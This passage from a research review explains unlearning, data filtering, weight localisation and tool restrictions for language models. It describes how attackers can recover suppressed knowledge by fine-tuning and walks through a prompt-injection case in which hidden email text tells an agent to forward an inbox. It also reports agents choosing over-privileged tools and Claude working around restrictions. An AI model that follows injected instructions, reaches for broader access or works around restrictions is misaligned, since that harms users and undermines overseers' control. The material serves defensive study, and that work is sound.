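Kodama and colleagues considered two ways in which unrelated training could restore a clause. It might shake the weights at random until a shallow erasure failed, or it might push them back along the path that erasure had taken. For each neuron and clause, they compared d₀, the difference between the erased and original weights, with d_f, the change during further training. They split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and calculated

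parallel fraction = ‖parallel part of d_f‖ / ‖d_f‖.

Suppose erasure lowered four weights by 0.1 each. Raising all four by 0.05 gives a fraction of 1, while raising two and lowering two by 0.05 gives 0. The fraction would average about 0.42 for a random change to four weights and about 0.29 for a random change to eight. After training on unrelated clauses, the fraction for target clauses averaged between 0.98 and 1.00 for both gradient ascent and task vectors.

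This is strong evidence against random drift, but weaker evidence that the weights retraced their path. The measure ignores sign, so moving further in the direction of erasure would also score 1. The variables in a clause also play identical roles, so training may tend to raise or lower their weights together whatever the cause. Clauses that were never erased had high fractions too, often above 0.95. However, the return of the target clause suggests that the weights moved at least partly back.

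In language models, the size of a weight change matters less than its location. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, explain this with the gradient for a single weight. If a layer computes y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, then

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) x_j.

Training cannot change a weight while its input x_j is zero. An edit to weights that are active only on forgotten material would therefore survive later training on other texts. But real weights are rarely that specialised, and an attacker who has some of the forgotten material can use it to activate the edited weights again.

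Chen and colleagues scored whether unlearning had changed the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They tested the score on 30 versions of two small Llama models, using TOFU's invented authors. Models with higher scores tended to regain less knowledge after training on both forgotten and retained material (rank correlation −0.78). The correlation was weaker for the overall size of the change (−0.36). Without the models treated with the team's own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. That method sets the selected weights to zero, and it greatly reduced relearning. But in Qwen2.5-14B it also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and the model still answered 42.9% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly.

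### Features that share the same directions

Developers might prefer to delete a feature outright, but networks often represent more features than they have dimensions. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. In their main setting, two attributes, A and B, use opposite directions on the same axis. Their joint contribution to the hidden layer is

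e_B (x_B − x_A),

where x_A and x_B are their strengths and e_B is B's direction. Removing this axis removes both attributes.

Even when the directions are not exactly opposite, separating them has a cost. If their cosine similarity is ρ, any linear edit that preserves A and removes B must amplify some activations by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²).

This is about 2.3 when ρ is −0.9 and 7.1 when it is −0.99. In the experiments with opposite directions, deleting B's direction raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output side to suppress B left A's error unchanged.

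That suppression was partly reversible. With the hidden layer frozen, training reduced the network's detection of B to chance, with an AUC of 0.505. Samanta and colleagues then restored only the bias that sets the threshold for B's output to a value saved before suppression, which raised the AUC to 0.815. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the network detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

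A larger output alone would not have shown recovery. Replacing B's suppressed score with its absolute value also raised the output, but more strongly for inputs with only A than for inputs with only B, and the AUC fell to 0.159. Someone who tested only inputs containing B could have mistaken this for recovery.

Restoring the bias stopped working when suppression could also change the hidden layer. When the whole network trained at the same rate, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and the AUC after restoring the bias was 0.501. Adding a trainable layer between the frozen hidden layer and the output had a similar effect, with an AUC of 0.538.

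Training the other outputs caused most of this weakening. The researchers took suppressed networks, unfroze the hidden layer, and trained only the 15 outputs for features other than B. The length of B's direction fell to 0.0025 when B appeared in the inputs, but stayed at 0.2 when they set B to zero throughout. B was statistically independent of the other features, so its contribution only interfered with reconstructing them. In the hand-worked network, the retained task instead preserved the neuron that detected "both", because computing "either" depended on that neuron. A retain set may therefore preserve unwanted knowledge that helps with retained tasks and weaken knowledge that interferes with them.

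The weakened networks still contained some information about B. A linear probe performed close to chance, but a more flexible classifier detected B with an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the hidden layer reduced the classifier's AUC to 0.506.

Shared directions help explain why it is hard to delete a feature cleanly, but they are a weaker explanation for why hidden features return. Restoring the bias worked almost as well (0.811) when A and B started in perpendicular directions, although B still had to share the four dimensions with the other features.

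### How far the toy results carry

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way. Their features were independent, whereas facts in real text are related. They also raised an output bias in a small transformer, but this increases the chosen word's probability by simple algebra, so the result is weak evidence about recovery. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

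Results from small and large networks agree most closely on distillation. Starting from new weights prevented the fast recovery seen when training adjusted the old weights, both for the clauses Kodama and colleagues studied and for the Korean that Lee, Foote and colleagues tested.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a simple picture of wrappers near the output. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that the hardest examples to unlearn depend on long pathways close to the output, where a late wrapper should easily block them. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing late layers failed to erase knowledge across languages, while changing early ones ruined the models' multilingual abilities. The paper's method therefore targets layers whose representations vary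 little between languages.

If fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, as Deeb and Roger's birthday test suggests, later training may be able to erase fine-tuned facts with the same small changes that only hide knowledge from pretraining.

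## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of the weights or cut out of them?

Developers can keep a good deal of dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training data. They can also remove knowledge after training, but this works best if, during training, they steered it into weights they can delete. Both approaches have held up in relearning tests that ordinary unlearning fails. Neither stops someone who has the weights and enough of the missing material from teaching it to the model.

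### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch to see whether filtering the training data could keep out the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions. To build the filter, they used Llama 3.3 70B to search 15,231 papers on those subjects for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. A second check left 6,178 terms, and a program then flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

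The strong filter discards every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which uses more specialised and instructional text. The weak filter does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it uses a small classifier, ModernBERT, to select which flagged documents to keep. This reduced the share of documents removed in the final phase to 4.96%. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

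Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two subsets that are harder to guess. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model scores each answer separately, without the alternatives in the prompt. Chance is about 25% on both.

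| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the model scored each answer separately, the strong filter reduced its accuracy to chance. On multiple choice, it stayed about 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Those 10 points may come partly from skill at multiple-choice tests and partly from biology in the texts that the filter let through. The unfiltered model also knew fairly little, because the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full set of questions. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise be expert.

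The relearning results are more impressive. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after pretraining. They trained the models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which reroutes activations on harmful text, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted answers, then trains the model not to give them.

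Training the models on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept it out.

One attack, which directly altered the filtered models' activations, worked better than expected. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when they rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for choosing among options. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples, so developers can combine blocking with prevention.

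Teaching the models false biology worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added documents to the training data that a language model had rewritten to contain errors about biological threats. At best, this slowed relearning slightly, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test questions.

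### Finer filters and larger models

If a document about gardening contains one paragraph on disease, discarding the document loses the text on gardening, but keeping it teaches the model some medicine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore describes filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version of the filter, the model could read medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

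Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token replacement did no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Predicting text is a slightly unfair test for a model that has hardly seen the words, so they also used questions from two medical exams, on which the filtered models scored near chance.

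The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from other texts. Larger models gain more from learning the subject itself, and a filter removes the texts that teach it. The trend is encouraging, but 5 billion weights is far below the size of a frontier model.

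Filtering might also make a model harder to control, since the model may need to know a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a model only needs to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones to refuse in this test. This fits their finding that the filtered models were poor at finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease.

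Filtering training data seems better suited to keeping out unwanted facts than to preventing unwanted tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, but must get the details of a laboratory method from some source.

By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes,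 the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, omit a large set of viral proteins.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter has to catch dangerous text before the model learns from it. Localisation lets the model train on that text but confines what it learns to a reserved part of the network, which the developer then deletes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method for this, in which each text's label determines how training on that text updates the weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking.

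They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer, then treat training texts according to their labels:

| Label on the text | Computation | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Uses the whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Safe | Sets the reserved weights to zero | Other weights only |
| None, or uncertain | Uses the whole model | All weights |

The rule for safe texts trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

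A model with two weights shows why this can work. Suppose its score for a dangerous fact is a + b, where b is the reserved weight, and training should bring the score to 1. The loss is

½(a + b − 1)²,

which has the same slope for both weights. Ordinary training from zero therefore ends with a and b at ½, and deleting b leaves half the score. With masking, a stays at 0 while b rises to 1, so deleting b leaves nothing.

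The same example shows why a missing label may do little harm. Once b has reached 1, the error is zero, and an unlabelled text containing the fact no longer changes a. Shilov and colleagues call a similar effect absorption. They found that text on the target subject mainly updated a real model's reserved weights even without masking.

To measure how much knowledge still leaked into the other weights, they trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained normally on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so by this measure less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. If a filter missed the same texts, the model would learn from all of them. Leakage fell as models grew, but the models tested had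 only 8 million to 64 million weights.

The main test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia. The knowledge to remove was biology. Shilov and colleagues then trained the treated models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology text as well as an untreated model did.

| Treatment | Biology tokens needed to recover |
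|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original training text, or about 137 million tokens. An attacker would therefore have to supply roughly two-thirds as much biology as the untreated model learned from, which looks much more like reteaching the subject than unlocking it.

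Masking made the final model slightly worse on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues estimated that making up the difference would take 5% or 6% more computing. A weaker model may also relearn more slowly for reasons unrelated to biology. The researchers compared the masked model with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that both were equally good in general. The two relearning curves converged in the later stages. The experiment is good evidence that masking can match filtering, but not that it resists relearning better.

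Roland and colleagues use a related method to produce several versions of a model from one training run. They add a small module to each layer for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. An approved virologist could use the model with the virology module, while everyone else would use it without that module. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting modules worked about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, and training took a fifth of the compute.

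The modules had a clear advantage when half of the training texts lacked labels. On Roland and colleagues' scale, a score of 0.6 means the model is as good at the removed subject as the unfiltered model was after 60% of its training. The modules scored 0.60, while filtering scored 0.85 because the filtered model learned from every unlabelled text.

However, the separation is not strict. In the 800-million-weight model, about half of the batches on restricted subjects also updated the shared weights. The researchers allow this because it makes the modules more useful, even though some knowledge then remains when they delete one. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover more.

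### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

Masking requires a developer to plan ahead. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate dangerous knowledge in models that had already learned it. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

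REX finds the experts used more for dangerous text than for ordinary text, copies eight of them in every layer, and weakens the originals. Among the experts, training then updates only the copies on dangerous text and only the original experts on ordinary text. It updates the router on both. Extra loss terms train the router to send dangerous text to the copies. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a short round of RMU to the remaining model.

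In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this reduced the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the copies back raised it to 80.8%. The MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health.

Deletion accounted for only part of the drop. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Evidently, much of the knowledge was still in the remaining weights, and RMU only blocked access to it. Further training tends to undo that kind of block.

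Jin and colleagues tested this with 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning that left out the life sciences. A Qwen model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while one treated with REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. But the researchers reattached the copied experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb any biology that returned. Someone who downloads the released model would train it without them. Even with the copied experts attached during fine-tuning, Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. REX therefore lets a developer keep improving a model without restoring as much dangerous knowledge, but the test doesn't show that the released version would withstand an attacker.

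### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation can remove knowledge without the developer having to find where it is stored. The developer makes a model unlearn something, then trains a freshly initialized network to imitate that model's outputs. The new network doesn't learn knowledge that the old model keeps in its weights but doesn't express.

Lee and colleagues, whose bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, also tried this with three ordinary unlearning methods as the first step. The new networks relearned Korean or multiplication and division much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The result depends on the first step, and distillation helped less after RMU, which had left more of the forbidden arithmetic in the model's answers. The outputs could also carry subtler clues. If the old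 model gives 1948 an unusually low probability, for example, the new one may learn to do the same.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ by mixing them with random noise N:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ + αβN.

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β at 1 the network restarts from random weights. The developer then repairs the damaged network by training it to imitate the unlearned model. More damage slowed relearning, but the repair took more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtered training with 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

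These results come from small models trained on two artificial tasks. On WMDP, using Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. They did not test whether a full repair would remove the biology knowledge in WMDP as cleanly as it removed Korean.

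### Making relearning slower

Tamper-resistant fine-tuning tries to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover rather than remove it. The best-known method, TAR, simulates attacks during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. Jin and colleagues point out that the suppressed knowledge is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

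Applying resistance during pretraining looks more promising. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about one billion weights, the results were:

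| Treatment | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Teaching the last model the dangerous knowledge took 20 times as long as teaching a model that had never trained on the filtered-out documents. Like Rosati and colleagues' scrubbed model, it was harder to teach than a model that had never had the knowledge, so the method adds tamper resistance to prevention. Its advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little damage to general prediction.

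The absolute numbers are low. A filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of one book, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. A model can hardly learn medicine from one book, so part of what returned quickly was probably familiarity with how PubMed articles are written. Answering medical questions is a stricter test, and on it the model trained with gradient ascent still did worse than the filtered one at the end of a longer attack.

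### Wrong labels and neighbouring science

Filters miss some of the documents they target and wrongly flag others. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Rathi and Radford found that errors weaken filtering considerably. They compensated by lowering the threshold to discard more text, which let even poor classifiers filter well when the model had enough computing power to make up for the lost data. Masking and modules also help, because they still work when some labels are missing.

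No threshold helps when the same sentence teaches both vaccine and weapon design. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so neither keywords nor broad removal can separate them. It proposes marking dangerous sentences with a special token and training the model to answer dangerous questions only when the token is present. This preserves the useful science, but it deliberately blocks access to the dangerous knowledge without removing it. Roland and colleagues also accept that a clean separation may be impossible for closely related capabilities.

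The measured losses are mostly modest and are in neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences. After REX removed the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, 57% to 75% of the drop in the MMLU score came from ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions. The losses would mostly affect researchers in those fields.

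### What a model can work out from the rest

Removing every text about a subject may not remove the ability to reason about it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in a few of its training documents, although its developers had selected only English ones. Filtering individual tokens would catch those phrases but would miss text that helps a model with a subject without mentioning it, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge exists.

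Protein models give a clearer measure of this. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (uncertainty range 13% to 60%) at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, which they had learned from other proteins. Filtering did a lot of harm to predictions for retroviruses but close to none for the family that includes influenza.

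A developer can respond by filtering more widely. In one version, Maiwald and colleagues also removed non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones, and Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter removed chemistry and medicine along with biology. Each extension also removes more useful knowledge. Testing the finished model is more informative than checking the filter, because the test also covers what the model has inferred.

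### When the attacker has the missing data

An attacker with the weights can always train a filtered model on the data that was filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest protein model's performance on viral sequences with computing that would cost about $47 to $79. They also estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100 if a suitable set of texts were available.

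O'Brien and colleagues agree that training on 300 million tokens takes little compute, but they expect the text to be harder to get. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's data and questions, and collecting truly dangerous material would take even more expertise. This argument is reasonable for knowledge that is scattered or partly unpublished, but much weaker for viral proteins, whose sequences are already collected in public databases. It is also limited for ordinary web text, because others can still gather from the web whatever a developer filters out of a public crawl.

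## What does restricting a model's tools take away?

Restricting a model's tools takes away some of the actions it can cause but leaves its weights, and the knowledge stored in them, unchanged. This is a form of blocking in which the barrier can be ordinary software outside the model. Such software can guarantee that a particular action won't happen through a particular route, whatever the model has learned. The same result might still come about by another route, and the restriction doesn't limit what the model writes in its replies.

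### From text to actions

A language model on its own only produces text. A tool is a function that a program runs when the model asks for it, such as a web search, an email client, a file browser or a program that executes code. An AI agent is a model connected to tools in a loop. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write each step of the loop as

c_i = A(o_{i−1}),

where A is the agent, o_{i−1} is the latest text it received and c_i is its next action. The first text, o₀, is the user's request. If the action is a tool call, a program runs it and returns the result as o_i. The loop ends when the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps.

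A tool call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. For an email tool, the arguments include the recipient and the message. This structure makes tool calls easier to control than text, because a program can check a recipient against a list far more reliably than it can judge whether a paragraph is dangerous.

Developers can restrict a tool by telling the model not to use it, by not offering it, or by having outside software refuse certain calls. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, supports all three. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. A rule that blocks a whole tool removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only calls that match a pattern, such as commands that delete files.

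| Restriction | What the model can still do | What the restriction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to use the tool | Call the tool successfully | The model following the instruction |
| Not offering the tool | Write a call that no program will run | The program running only the tools on its list |
| Refusing certain calls | Attempt the call and receive an error | The rule covering every unwanted call |

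### Why instructions are not enough

An instruction works only as well as the model follows it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) measured how often agents choose a more powerful tool than a task needs. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that reads the user's whole workspace, including emails and files. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as connection errors.

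Six of the 11 models used a broad tool before trying every narrow one in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Tool faults made switching to a broad tool much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Some of this looks like ordinary troubleshooting, since in those 35 scenarios two of the three narrow tools had already failed. But the faults had nothing to do with permissions, and the broad tools exposed more data or bypassed safety checks.

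Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of broad tools. One such method cut Ministral-8B's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its use of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A system prompt that told models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed directly at reducing the use of broad tools lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, which is a large improvement but does not guarantee that the model will avoid them.

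### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principles behind enforced restrictions are older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight such principles for shared computers. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise the two that matter most here. Least privilege means operating with only the powers a job requires. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority.

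Restricting a model's tools guarantees that only the calls allowed by the rules will run. The software checks each call against the rules and returns an error if they don't allow it. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model chooses its calls, so it holds equally for a well-behaved model, a confused one and one that somebody has fine-tuned to misbehave. No method of refusal training or unlearning comes with a guarantee of this kind.

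The guarantee holds only if every call passes through the check and neither the agent nor an attacker can change the rules. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the check.

Complete mediation is also hard to achieve across a whole system. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code's permission rules check a tool call before it runs, while a sandbox, a separate barrier in the operating system, restricts commands and any programs they start. The sandbox doesn't cover the built-in tool for reading files, so a developer who wants to protect a file from both that tool and commands has to configure both the permission rules and the sandbox.

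Saltzer and Schroeder explain why developers overlook such gaps. Ordinary users don't try to reach things they shouldn't, so their use doesn't reveal unwanted access paths. Preventing all unauthorised use is also a negative requirement, so developers can't prove that a system meets it without showing that they anticipated every possible threat.

They advise refusing access by default and listing what the system permits. Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent with 40 tools from sending messages. If the developer forbids only the email tool, any of the other 39 might still be able to send one. If the developer instead permits only the two tools that the task needs, the developer has just those two to examine.

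### Sending a message without an email tool

A tool can do more than its name suggests. Suppose a company gives an agent access to a shared calendar but not to email. A user asks the agent to arrange a budget review with Dana. The agent creates the event, adds Dana as a guest and puts a summary of the budget in the notes. The calendar service then emails Dana an invitation that includes the notes.

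The restriction worked as promised, since the agent never used an email tool. But the company had blocked only one route to sending messages, and the calendar service provided another. The agent could send messages this way without intending to, or even knowing that the calendar sends invitations.

Security researchers call a program in the calendar's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the idea to agents and treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority. In this example, permission to edit the calendar includes permission to send email.

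The company could add a rule that allows new events only when

number of guests = 0.

This stops the invitations, but it also stops the agent from arranging a meeting, which was its task. Colleagues who open the shared calendar can still read the notes. If the company wants nothing to reach other people without approval, the agent needs a private calendar, or a person has to review each entry before it appears. Allowing invitations only to people the user has named would keep the agent more useful, but some messages would still get through.

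*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which developers can apply least privilege. For a calendar tool, they could decide whether to offer it at all, whether the current step needs it, whom the agent may invite, how much of the calendar it may read, and how much of this authority it may pass to a helper agent.

Checking each agent separately can still miss a route. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents in an organisation can combine. If one agent can write to the calendar and another emails everyone a daily summary of it, the first can cause emails even if its own calendar sends no invitations. Unexpected routes are also a problem in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended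 actions, including working around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

### Permissions that change with the task

Fixed rules are often too broad for one task and too narrow for another. Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, therefore uses a language model to write rules for each task and ordinary software to enforce them. Its main purpose is to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

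In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules only let the agent search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs tools for reading email and posting to Slack, so the language model proposes adding them to the rules. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a further change limits posts to that account. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The rules don't allow the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt and returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

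The language model that writes the rules could also fall for the hidden instruction. Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules P′ with the current set P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. A program for solving logical formulas checks this, without any judgement by a language model. Limiting Slack posts to one account passes the check. Adding an email tool fails, so it needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

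Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. They used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to generate the rules.

| Setup on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, a careful person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

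The agent completed ordinary tasks about as often with the automatic updates as without any defence. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with no noticeable drop in completed tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the success rate to 0%.

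These results are strong, but the 1.0% doesn't measure the formal guarantee, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion in that test to represent a careless user. The check on expansions therefore prevented nothing, and the protection came from the language model writing sensible rules and the software enforcing them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's results could lead the update step to relax the rules. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at that step, which raised the success rate only slightly.

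The 0% result depends on a person who reviews requests carefully. Only 6% of rule updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, which makes careful review more realistic. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. The figure suggests that an approval step may stop little in practice, though it doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been legitimate. Even so, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded in Progent's tests when every request was approved.

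Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a filter that chose the tools a task needed before the agent started and removed the rest. The filter let more attacks through, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Such a filter can only keep or remove a whole tool. If a task requires sending one email to Alice, the filter must either remove the email tool, which makes the task fail, or keep it, which lets the agent email anyone.

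CaMeL, another design from 2025, goes further. According to Shi and colleagues, it works out the sequence of steps and the permitted flow of data from the user's request alone, so untrusted text can't change the plan. They note that this requires changes inside the agent and affects how many tasks it completes. Later systems adjust permissions more finely. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, which limits the tools an agent sees at each step, and MiniScope, which works out a hierarchy of permissions and enforces the part a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

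In Progent's tests, the user is honest and the attacker is an outsider. If the user is the attacker, rules based on the user's request may permit the action that the developer wants to prevent. Progent handles this case with fixed rules that apply to every task. Task-specific rules can't permit a call that a fixed rule forbids.

### Removed knowledge can return through a tool

A search tool can supply knowledge that a developer has kept out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained without texts on dangerous biology. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book prompt contained only the question, while the open-book prompt also included the abstract.

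O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book version and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book one. Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to read about them. The small gap on the open-book version may mean that background knowledge helps a model use what it reads.

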